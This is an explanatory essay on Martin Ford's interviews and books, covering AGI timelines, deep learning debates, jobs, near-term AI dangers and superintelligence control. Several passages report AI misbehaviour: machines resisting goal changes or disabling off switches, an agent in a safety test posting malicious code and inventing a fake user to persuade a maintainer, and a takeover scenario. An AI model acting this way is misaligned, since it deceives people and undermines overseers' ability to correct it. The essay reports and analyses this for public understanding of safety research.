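| 2188 | 1 | 170 |
| 2200 | 1 | 182 |

The 18 waiting times add up to 1,465 years, so the mean is about 81 years, which gives a date of 2099. The median is 2093, halfway between the ninth answer (2088) and the tenth (2098). Ford notes that most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050. Only one of his 18 answers, 2040, falls in that range. Three are earlier, and the other 14 are 2068 or later.

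The refusals don't explain the difference. If all five researchers who declined to guess had privately expected AGI very early, the median for the whole group would have been 2068, and if they had all expected it very late, it would have been 2118. But the guesses were clearly rough. Eight of the 18 are exactly 50, 100 or 150 years after 2018, so they look more like ways of saying "a long time" than calculations.

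Many researchers have since brought their dates forward. AI Impacts, the research group whose list of surveys Ford used for his comparison, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median estimate was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, told Ford that AGI might take 50 or 100 years, but in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, gave an estimate of five to ten years in March 2025.

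Kurzweil kept his prediction of 2029 in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Brooks remains sceptical, and reviews his own predictions every January. In September 2025 he argued that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by learning from video, because human hands depend heavily on touch. That claim is much narrower than his guess of 2200 for AGI. If AGI arrives by 2035, as LeCun and Hassabis now think possible, 14 of the 18 guesses Ford collected will have been more than 30 years too late.

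### Deep learning and its critics

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks. Each connection in the network has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training means finding good weights. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto explained training to Ford by first describing a slow method that also works. It changes one weight slightly, runs the network on some examples, keeps the change if the answers improve, and then does the same for the next weight. Backpropagation, which researchers use instead, works backwards from the error in the answer to compute whether each weight should go up or down, for all the weights at once, which makes it about a billion times faster in a network with a billion weights.

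In 2012 two of Hinton's students used deep learning to win a major image recognition contest with almost half the error rate of the best rival systems. By 2018 everyone Ford interviewed accepted that deep learning was useful, but they disagreed about whether it would be enough for AGI.

The alternative is hybrid AI, which joins neural networks to other methods such as explicit rules, symbols or causal models. Hinton thought this was a mistake. He compared its supporters to car makers who admit that electric motors are good and then use one to inject petrol into the engine. LeCun was milder. He agreed that networks need some built-in structure, and had invented one kind himself for recognising images, but he doubted they would need special machinery for logic. He thought they lacked a way to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. A person can learn to drive in 15 hours without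 crashing, whereas a car learning by trial and error would have to drive off a cliff 10,000 times.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, argued for other methods using the example of building a factory. A neural network couldn't learn to do this from billions of earlier construction projects, because no such data exists. The machine would have to make plans and reason about physical structures. He also pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, was already a hybrid that used a neural network to judge positions and a conventional search algorithm to look ahead.

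Ford groups Gary Marcus, Judea Pearl, Joshua Tenenbaum and David Ferrucci with those who saw deep learning as one tool among several, but their other work shows that they wanted to add quite different things to it. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in a January 2018 paper that networks needed too much data and coped badly with unfamiliar situations, and he wanted to add symbols and rules. Pearl argued that machines need a model of cause and effect. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, and a machine can't learn that difference from records of barometers and storms alone. Tenenbaum wanted machines to start with something like an infant's grasp of objects and of other people's aims. Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's quiz champion Watson, founded a company to pursue more general intelligence through language understanding.

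Hinton's side of this argument has held up better so far. He told Ford that a network can train on ordinary text by predicting each next word, because the text contains the right answer, and the developers of today's language models started with that method. Their systems can write software and prove new theorems, even though the developers didn't first build in rules of logic or a causal model. But Hinton also expected it to be "quite a long time" before networks reasoned as well as people, and their reasoning improved much sooner than that suggests.

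The critics' partial reply is that current systems use conventional software, such as search engines, code interpreters and proof checkers. Whether that makes them hybrids depends partly on the definition. The network often controls when the tools are used, so it is more like a person with a calculator than an electric motor injecting petrol.

LeCun now disagrees with much of the industry about how to reach human-level AI, and he considers language models a dead end. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, formerly Facebook, to start a company that builds world models, systems that learn to predict how a situation will develop. He told Ford in 2018 that AI lacked this ability.

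### Could people control a superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human being. The alignment problem is how to ensure that a highly capable AI does what people want and stays under their control. Ford interviewed Bostrom mainly to give concerns about this problem a fair hearing. Bostrom feared that a very competent AI could be dangerous without being malicious. In his example, a capable enough machine told to make paperclips could make more of them by taking control away from people. He thought almost any other goal would lead to something similar if a machine pursued it to the limit.

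Ford asked Bostrom why a machine with the goal of making paperclips wouldn't change its goals, as people do. Bostrom answered that it would evaluate any new goal by its current ones. Giving up the paperclip goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine would try to prevent the change.

Russell shared the concern. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. He proposed building machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but remain unsure what those preferences are.

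A made-up example shows why this helps. A robot believes that its plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 20 percent chance of costing her 20. If it goes ahead, the average result is 8 minus 4, or 4 points. If it lets her switch it off, and she knows what she wants, she blocks the plan whenever it is bad and the average rises to 8. Her veto adds 4 points, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, her veto adds only 1 point, and if it is certain, the veto adds nothing. This is why Russell called uncertainty the margin of safety.

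The weak point is that the owner has to understand the plan well enough to judge it, which is a lot to assume if the robot is far cleverer than she is. Developers would also have to work out how to give a modern neural network this kind of uncertainty, since they do not write down its goals as they would in the example.

Hassabis took a middle position. He thought Bostrom had identified real technical questions that needed much more research, but he was "very confident" that people could manage the risks. He expected most AI systems to stop being black boxes over the following decade. That decade ends in 2028, and researchers still can't explain most of what goes on inside a large model.

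LeCun thought the scenario was unrealistic, and said that worrying about control in 2018 was like worrying about brakes and safety belts before anyone had invented the engine. He told Ford that the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone, not intelligence. That doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, in which a machine would seek power only because power is useful for making paperclips. LeCun's better argument was that nobody would give a machine one goal and hope for the best. People would train machines to behave well, as they train children. He also rejected the idea that AI could improve itself from the level of a rat to far beyond humans within months, because every physical process eventually runs short of something.

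Others mainly thought the danger was too far away to worry about. Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, compared such worry in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the main American AI society in 2016. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 percent expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years and 25 percent said it would never come. Russell objected at the time that superintelligence could be a danger even if it was more than 25 years away.

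In a 2017 essay, Brooks objected that people see a machine do one thing well and assume it has all the abilities a human would need to do the same. In a passage Mind Matters quotes from Ford's book, he complains about people who watch videos of robots and expect mass unemployment tomorrow. This is a good warning about demonstrations, but it gives no reason to think machines will never acquire the other abilities.

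### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In 2018 Hinton and Bengio were both sceptical about the danger of superintelligent AI. Hinton told Ford that nuclear war and a lethal engineered virus were much bigger threats than AI, and that people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems". Bengio said he considered runaway superintelligence science fiction, though he said things might be different in a few decades.

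*Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) dates the start of Hinton's public campaign to 2023, when he left Google, about five years after the interviews with Ford. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The following month, at the annual Toronto lectures named after him, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and nobody knew how to keep it under control, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*.

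One of Hinton's reasons follows from something he explained to Ford in 2018. He said that people have to teach each other by example because no two brains have the same wiring, so connection strengths can't be copied from one to another. Copies of an AI model do have the same wiring, and Hinton argued in 2023 that thousands of them could therefore each learn something different and share all of it by exchanging weights. This is a good reason to expect AI to overtake people, but controlling it is a separate problem.

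On control, the Toronto lectures raised doubts about LeCun's comparison with children. Developers do now train models to behave, partly by having people rate their answers. But Hinton and Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind that technique, called it a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a model for getting high scores, not for having the goal of helping. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code online. The agent then invented another user to help persuade the person in charge of the software that the code was reasonable. Field quotes Christiano as saying that it "ran into humans as an obstacle." One test is far from the AI takeover that Christiano thinks could happen within three years, but the agent treated people much as Bostrom's paperclip machine would, despite the sort of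 training that LeCun expected to prevent this.

Bengio has also acted on his new view by launching LawZero in June 2025, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could serve as a check on systems that do. LeCun still thinks that fears of human extinction are misplaced. He, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, so expertise in neural networks evidently doesn't settle the question. Hinton's change of mind is also a reason to consider his arguments and not only his reputation, since he was just as eminent when he told Ford not to worry.

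Autonomous weapons were a nearer concern in 2018, and more of the interviewees wanted action on them. Hassabis supported a ban, Bengio campaigned against "killer robots", and Hinton wanted countries to treat weapons that kill without a human decision the way they treat chemical weapons. Russell's main argument was that five people in a control room could launch ten million such weapons, because the weapons wouldn't need pilots. LeCun completely disagreed with calling them weapons of mass destruction, and expected armies to use AI for more precise attacks. Bostrom doubted that keeping a human in the loop would achieve much if that human was a 19-year-old pressing a button whenever "Fire" came up on a screen. He cared more about having someone to hold responsible.

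### Jobs and basic income

Several interviewees held views on work close to Ford's. Bengio told Ford that the prospect of large job losses wasn't overhyped, and that the main uncertainty was whether they would take one decade or three. Russell thought any job that employers hire people for by the hundred was exposed to automation, because employers were already using those people as robots. He also shared Ford's doubts about retraining, because the world needs a few million data scientists, not a billion.

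LeCun did not expect mass unemployment. Economists had told him that a technology spreads only as fast as people learn to use it, which limits how many people it can leave behind at once. That limit held for office computers, but it is weaker for software that takes instructions in plain English. He also expected people to pay more for human work as machine-made goods got cheaper. He said a Blu-ray player full of lasers and processors cost $46, while a handmade ceramic salad bowl cost about $500. Ford replied that not everyone has a talent they can sell. LeCun also expected AI to change radiologists' jobs rather than eliminate them, and so far he has been right.

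Opinions on a basic income were mixed. Hinton called it "a very sensible idea". Bengio wanted pilot experiments, and Bostrom argued that if everyone shares the risk of superintelligence, everyone should get part of the gains. LeCun said every economist he had talked to seemed to be against it and preferred other kinds of redistribution. Like Ford, Russell worried that people would have too little reason to get a good education. Ng has favoured a conditional version that would pay unemployed people to study.

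For more detail on the economics, Ford turned to James Manyika, a former robotics researcher who then chaired McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. The institute's December 2017 report, *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, estimated that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities but fewer than 5 percent of whole occupations. By 2030, automation might displace 400 million workers worldwide (about 15 percent) in the report's middle scenario and 800 million (about 30 percent) in its fastest. Up to 375 million people might have to change to a different kind of occupation.

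Those numbers resemble Ford's, but the institute drew a different conclusion. It expected rising incomes, aging populations and more construction to create enough new work in most scenarios, and it considered the transition the hard part. American unemployment is still so low that the fastest scenario looks very unlikely on the original timetable. Manyika joined Google in 2022, and in 2023 he and the economist Michael Spence argued that AI could end the long slowdown in productivity growth if governments encouraged firms to use it to assist workers as well as replace them.

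Ng is still optimistic about jobs. In March 2025 he wrote that some people were advising others not to learn programming because AI would automate it, and he predicted that we would look back on this as some of the worst career advice ever given. He argued that more people should code as coding gets easier. He could be right even if companies are hiring fewer junior programmers, as the payroll data suggest, because many of the new coders would be marketers or scientists who program as part of another job.

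Hinton's view is now closer to Ford's. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits. He blamed capitalism, not the technology. He had made a similar point to Ford in 2018, saying that the effects of higher productivity depend entirely on the social system. But he has become less satisfied with a basic income. In a June 2025 interview, he said it would keep people from starving, but that many people get their dignity from their jobs.

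## What does Ford himself think AI will do for people, and which dangers worry him?

Ford published *Rule of the Robots* in 2021, three years after those interviews, and it covers much more than jobs. His central claim is that AI is becoming a utility like electricity, which he calls "the electricity of intelligence" (quoted in BCG Henderson Institute's *Rule of the Robots with Martin Ford*).

### AI as electricity

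Ford expects AI to power as wide a range of products as electricity does. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford*, a 2021 podcast interview, he told Mason that cloud computing delivers AI the way power lines deliver electricity. A business can rent AI over the internet without owning a data centre. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to sell it, which pushes down the price, and they offer tools that customers can use without a doctorate in computer science. Ford expects people to become so dependent on AI that losing it would be as serious as a power cut.

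The history of electricity also suggests that the change will take time. Ford told ModernCTO that early factories ran all their machines from one central steam engine. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the rest of the layout. They took decades to give each machine its own motor, which was far more efficient. AI could spread faster because most businesses already have the internet connection they need, but they still have to reorganise their work around AI.

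Ford admits that his comparison of AI with electricity has a flaw. According to a review of the book from the IET, a British engineering institution, nearly everyone thinks of electricity as good, whereas people can use AI to invade someone's privacy or launch weapons. A second flaw matters more to the risks of depending on AI. Electricity is much the same whoever supplies it, but one AI model may answer a question correctly while another gets it wrong. People notice a power cut at once, but a faulty AI system can produce plausible mistakes for months before anybody notices, so relying on AI could be riskier than Ford's comparison with a blackout suggests.

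### Science and medicine

Ford hopes above all that AI will speed up innovation. When Mason asked about a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, Ford credited part of the gain to efficiency and automated jobs, but thought AI's use in science might matter more. He believes the world can't deal with climate change or the next pandemic without much more innovation, and that AI is the best tool for producing it.

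His main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and a gene determines their order. The chain folds almost instantly into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists had spent 50 years trying to predict the shape from the order, and finding one shape in a laboratory could take years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on shapes that laboratories had already found, and by 2020 many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. The company has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Around the time *Architects of Intelligence* came out, Ford was already telling French that protein folding would have important implications for new drugs (*There’s A Bigger Problem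 Than AI, According to this Artificial Intelligence Expert*).

Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that attaches to it and blocks it. Finding out whether the molecule is safe and works in patients still takes years of trials. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight to test. If AI cuts the design work to one year, the total falls only from twelve years to nine.

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, in September 2026. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years, even if all goes well. AI has helped produce a serious candidate, but supporting Ford's larger claim about medicine would still take approved drugs that work better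 or arrive sooner than they would have without AI.

Some medical benefits may come sooner. In a 2023 interview with Bottom Line Personal about ChatGPT, Ford cited, among other examples, a Hungarian clinic where the cancer detection rate rose by 13 percent with AI screening. That is encouraging, though finding more cancers saves lives only if some of the extra patients benefit from earlier treatment.

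Ford ends *Rule of the Robots* with two possible futures. In the one he compares to *Star Trek*, technology has eliminated poverty and people spend their time on things they find rewarding. He compares the other to *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. He fears that people with no prospects will withdraw into virtual reality, video games and drugs, not that machines will enslave them. "The more dystopian outcome is the default, if we don't intervene," he says in *Artificial intelligence*, an October 2021 interview in The Irish Times. He calls himself an optimist because he expects governments to intervene, for example with a guaranteed basic income.

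### The nearer dangers

Ford's ranking of the dangers other than job losses varies. He listed cyberattacks first for French, followed by biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. In Roland Berger's *The rise of artificial intelligence and the idea of singularity* (2018), he put privacy and weapons before hacking. But he consistently ranks all of these above superintelligence, because they require only technology that already exists or soon will.

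Ford worries about cyberattacks because companies are connecting more and more devices to the internet and letting software run them without supervision. An attacker who gets in can do more damage, and there may be no person watching who could stop it. Ford thinks only AI will be able to defend networks of that size, but attackers will use AI too. Some attacks don't require breaking into a computer. In an experiment he describes, four small black and white stickers on a stop sign made an image recognition system of the kind used in self-driving cars identify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

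Deepfakes are convincing audio or video recordings of things that never happened. Ford imagines someone faking a politician's voice just before an election, when there is little time to expose the fraud and many voters will never hear the denial. Something very similar happened in Slovakia two years after his book came out, when a fake recording of the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seeming to discuss rigging the vote spread online two days before the September 2023 election. His party came second, though nobody can say whether the recording changed the result. Ford expects detection software to improve, but he also expects forgers to stay slightly ahead of it, as writers of computer viruses have.

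Ford is pessimistic about autonomous weapons. He describes hundreds of drones attacking the US Capitol and using facial recognition to find and kill particular politicians, a scenario based on *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film that Stuart Russell helped make. The drones would need to be "no more intelligent than an iPhone", and a small group could build them by modifying commercial models. Ford supports a United Nations effort to ban such weapons but considers their development a "near certainty", because the United States, Russia and China each fear that a rival would cheat. His assessment seems right, and cheating would be easier than with chemical weapons. An inspector can look for a chemical plant, but a remotely piloted drone may need only new software to attack without a pilot.

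Biased algorithms result from the same kind of learning that Ford expects to threaten predictable work. If a company's managers used to favour men, software trained on their hiring decisions can learn to do the same. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Ford wants independent checks on such systems, and told French that several researchers thought AI might eventually help to reduce discrimination. One reason for hope is that software is easier to test than a manager, since an auditor can submit the same CV a thousand times with only the name changed.

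Ford illustrates the loss of privacy with a shooting that police solved using facial recognition. In February 2019, a man in Indiana shot another man during a fight in a park, and a witness filmed it. The police uploaded an image to a system from the company Clearview AI, which matched it to a social media video with the gunman's name in the description. They solved the case in 20 minutes, even though the man had no driver's licence or previous arrests and so was unlikely to be in the usual police databases. The system was useful because it could identify almost anyone whose face had appeared online, and it alarmed people for the same reason.

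To deal with these dangers, Ford wants a specialist agency for AI, like the US agencies that regulate medicines and aircraft. It would regulate particular uses of AI but not research. He worries about too much regulation as well as too little, and told Future of Business and Tech that a public backlash could slow down AI, which he sees as the main tool for solving problems such as climate change. His distinction between research and use suits a hiring program, which harms nobody until a company uses it, better than a model that could cause harm while its developers are still testing it.

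### China and the United States

Ford devotes a large section of *Rule of the Robots* to what he considers an AI arms race between China and the West. He told The Irish Times that life in China would become "more Orwellian", with the state tracking every aspect of it, and that China could export its surveillance technology and the values behind it. He conceded that crime rates collapse under this kind of surveillance, and that some people might accept it for that reason.

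Surveillance can also strengthen an AI industry. Ford told Mason that whoever owns a lot of data has an advantage, though he was talking about Tesla's cars. *AI and the State in China*, a study of facial recognition companies, describes how police contracts can give companies this advantage. The police film people from many angles and hire a company to analyse the video. The company uses the video to improve its algorithms, and if it can reuse them, it can sell a better product to shops. The researchers identified 10,677 AI contracts from local police departments and other public security bodies, so the state provides these companies with both money and data.

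Ford thinks the United States should invest more in AI and not limit research, because the West "can't afford to fall behind China". This is hard to reconcile with his view that competition and distrust between major countries make a weapons ban so unlikely, since a faster race would probably increase both.

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Since November 19 the US government has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The next day, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report warning that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to customise. Ford had worried about China exporting surveillance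 tools, but a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers need not send any data to China, so the risk lies more in hidden flaws and dependence on a foreign supplier.

### Superintelligence

Ford spoke more respectfully about superintelligence in 2021 than in 2015, but he still thought it was a long way off. In June 2015 Worrall asked him about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Ford called this "definitely science fiction", then added that Hawking might have a point in the very long term. That August, Tian and Mahajan paraphrased him as saying that mass unemployment was a more realistic worry than Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He said a smart computer might design ever better versions of itself and leave people behind, but "I don't think we're close to that".

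The threat of superintelligent AI came up again in Ford's conversation at the White House in July 2016, but his website post about the conversation doesn't record what he said about it (Ford, 2016). In March 2018 he told Roland Berger that he did not take the singularity "especially seriously". The term means a period of incomprehensibly fast technological change, which people usually associate with superintelligence. He described the alignment problem to French as "much more futuristic and speculative" than the other dangers. By 2021 he was calling loss of control "a legitimate concern", and told Mason that a superintelligent machine might harm people in ways nobody intended. But he thought this was at least decades away, and perhaps 50 or 100 years.

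Ford's timeline was long partly because he expected progress in deep learning to slow. He argued in *Rule of the Robots* that developers could not keep improving AI mainly by building larger networks and training them on more data. The computing power behind leading projects was doubling every 3.4 months. Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, had said that an experiment costing millions of dollars could never grow into one costing hundreds of millions, because nobody could afford it.

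Ford also doubted that larger networks would come to understand the world. He cited a DeepMind system that played the video game *Breakout* better than any human. The player moves a paddle to hit a ball, and when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the system played terribly. Ford concluded that it had no concept of a paddle as an object, and thought it "very unlikely" that more layers and more data would fix this.

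OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year after the book came out. The company spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Pesenti had thought spending that much was impossible. Larger models turned out to be much more capable, so Ford was wrong about how soon progress would slow. But he was partly right that size alone would not be enough, since developers have also introduced new methods, such as training models to reason step by step.

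Ford does not appear to have changed his ranking of the dangers after ChatGPT's release. In May, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and over 300 others had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The dangers Ford raised in an interview with Bottom Line Personal that year were cloned voices, lost careers, and insurers using AI to decide whether to pay for treatment. He describes the 2026 edition of *Rise of the Robots* as a book about generative AI, robotics and their effects on the economy. In the published excerpt, he reports that many people in the field expect superintelligence soon after AGI, but he gives no view on whether anyone could control it, so it is unclear whether he still considers loss of control a distant problem.

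Ford's ranking of the dangers depended mainly on timing. He told French and Mason that worrying too much about superintelligence would distract people from harms that were already happening. That argument is reasonable if superintelligence is 50 years away, but much weaker if AGI might arrive in about five, as many of the experts he now cites believe.

People who worry most about losing control of AI also object that a distant danger can need early work. Russell had made the same point about Etzioni's poll, and he returns to it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an essay based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In the book he asks whether anyone who spotted an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would say it was too soon to worry. Russell takes unemployment seriously too, and The Next Web quotes his warning that machines could push wages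 "below the poverty line" for people who can't compete for skilled jobs. But he doesn't think a nearer problem is a reason to put off work on a more distant one. The two problems also differ in how easily people could recover from a mistake. A government can start paying a basic income a few years late, though people who needed it sooner would suffer terribly, but people who had lost control of a superintelligence might never get it back.

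Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks there may be very little time, and told Rodriguez in a September 2025 podcast interview that AGI could arrive by 2029. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he wrote with colleagues, competition between the United States and China speeds up the development of superintelligence and could end with a misaligned AI taking over. If he is right, Ford's advice to compete harder with China would increase the danger. The scenario is a forecast that depends on many uncertain steps. But Ford's case for giving the problem less attention also depended on a forecast, and the experts Ford cites have moved their predicted dates closer to Kokotajlo's.

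Ford has nevertheless supported research on alignment since at least 2018. He thinks the danger is real, even if remote, so some specialists should work on it while the public concentrates on jobs, security and weapons. He gave French two examples of organisations doing this work, OpenAI and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute closed in April 2024, and OpenAI is now one of the companies competing to build the kind of AI this research was meant to make safe.
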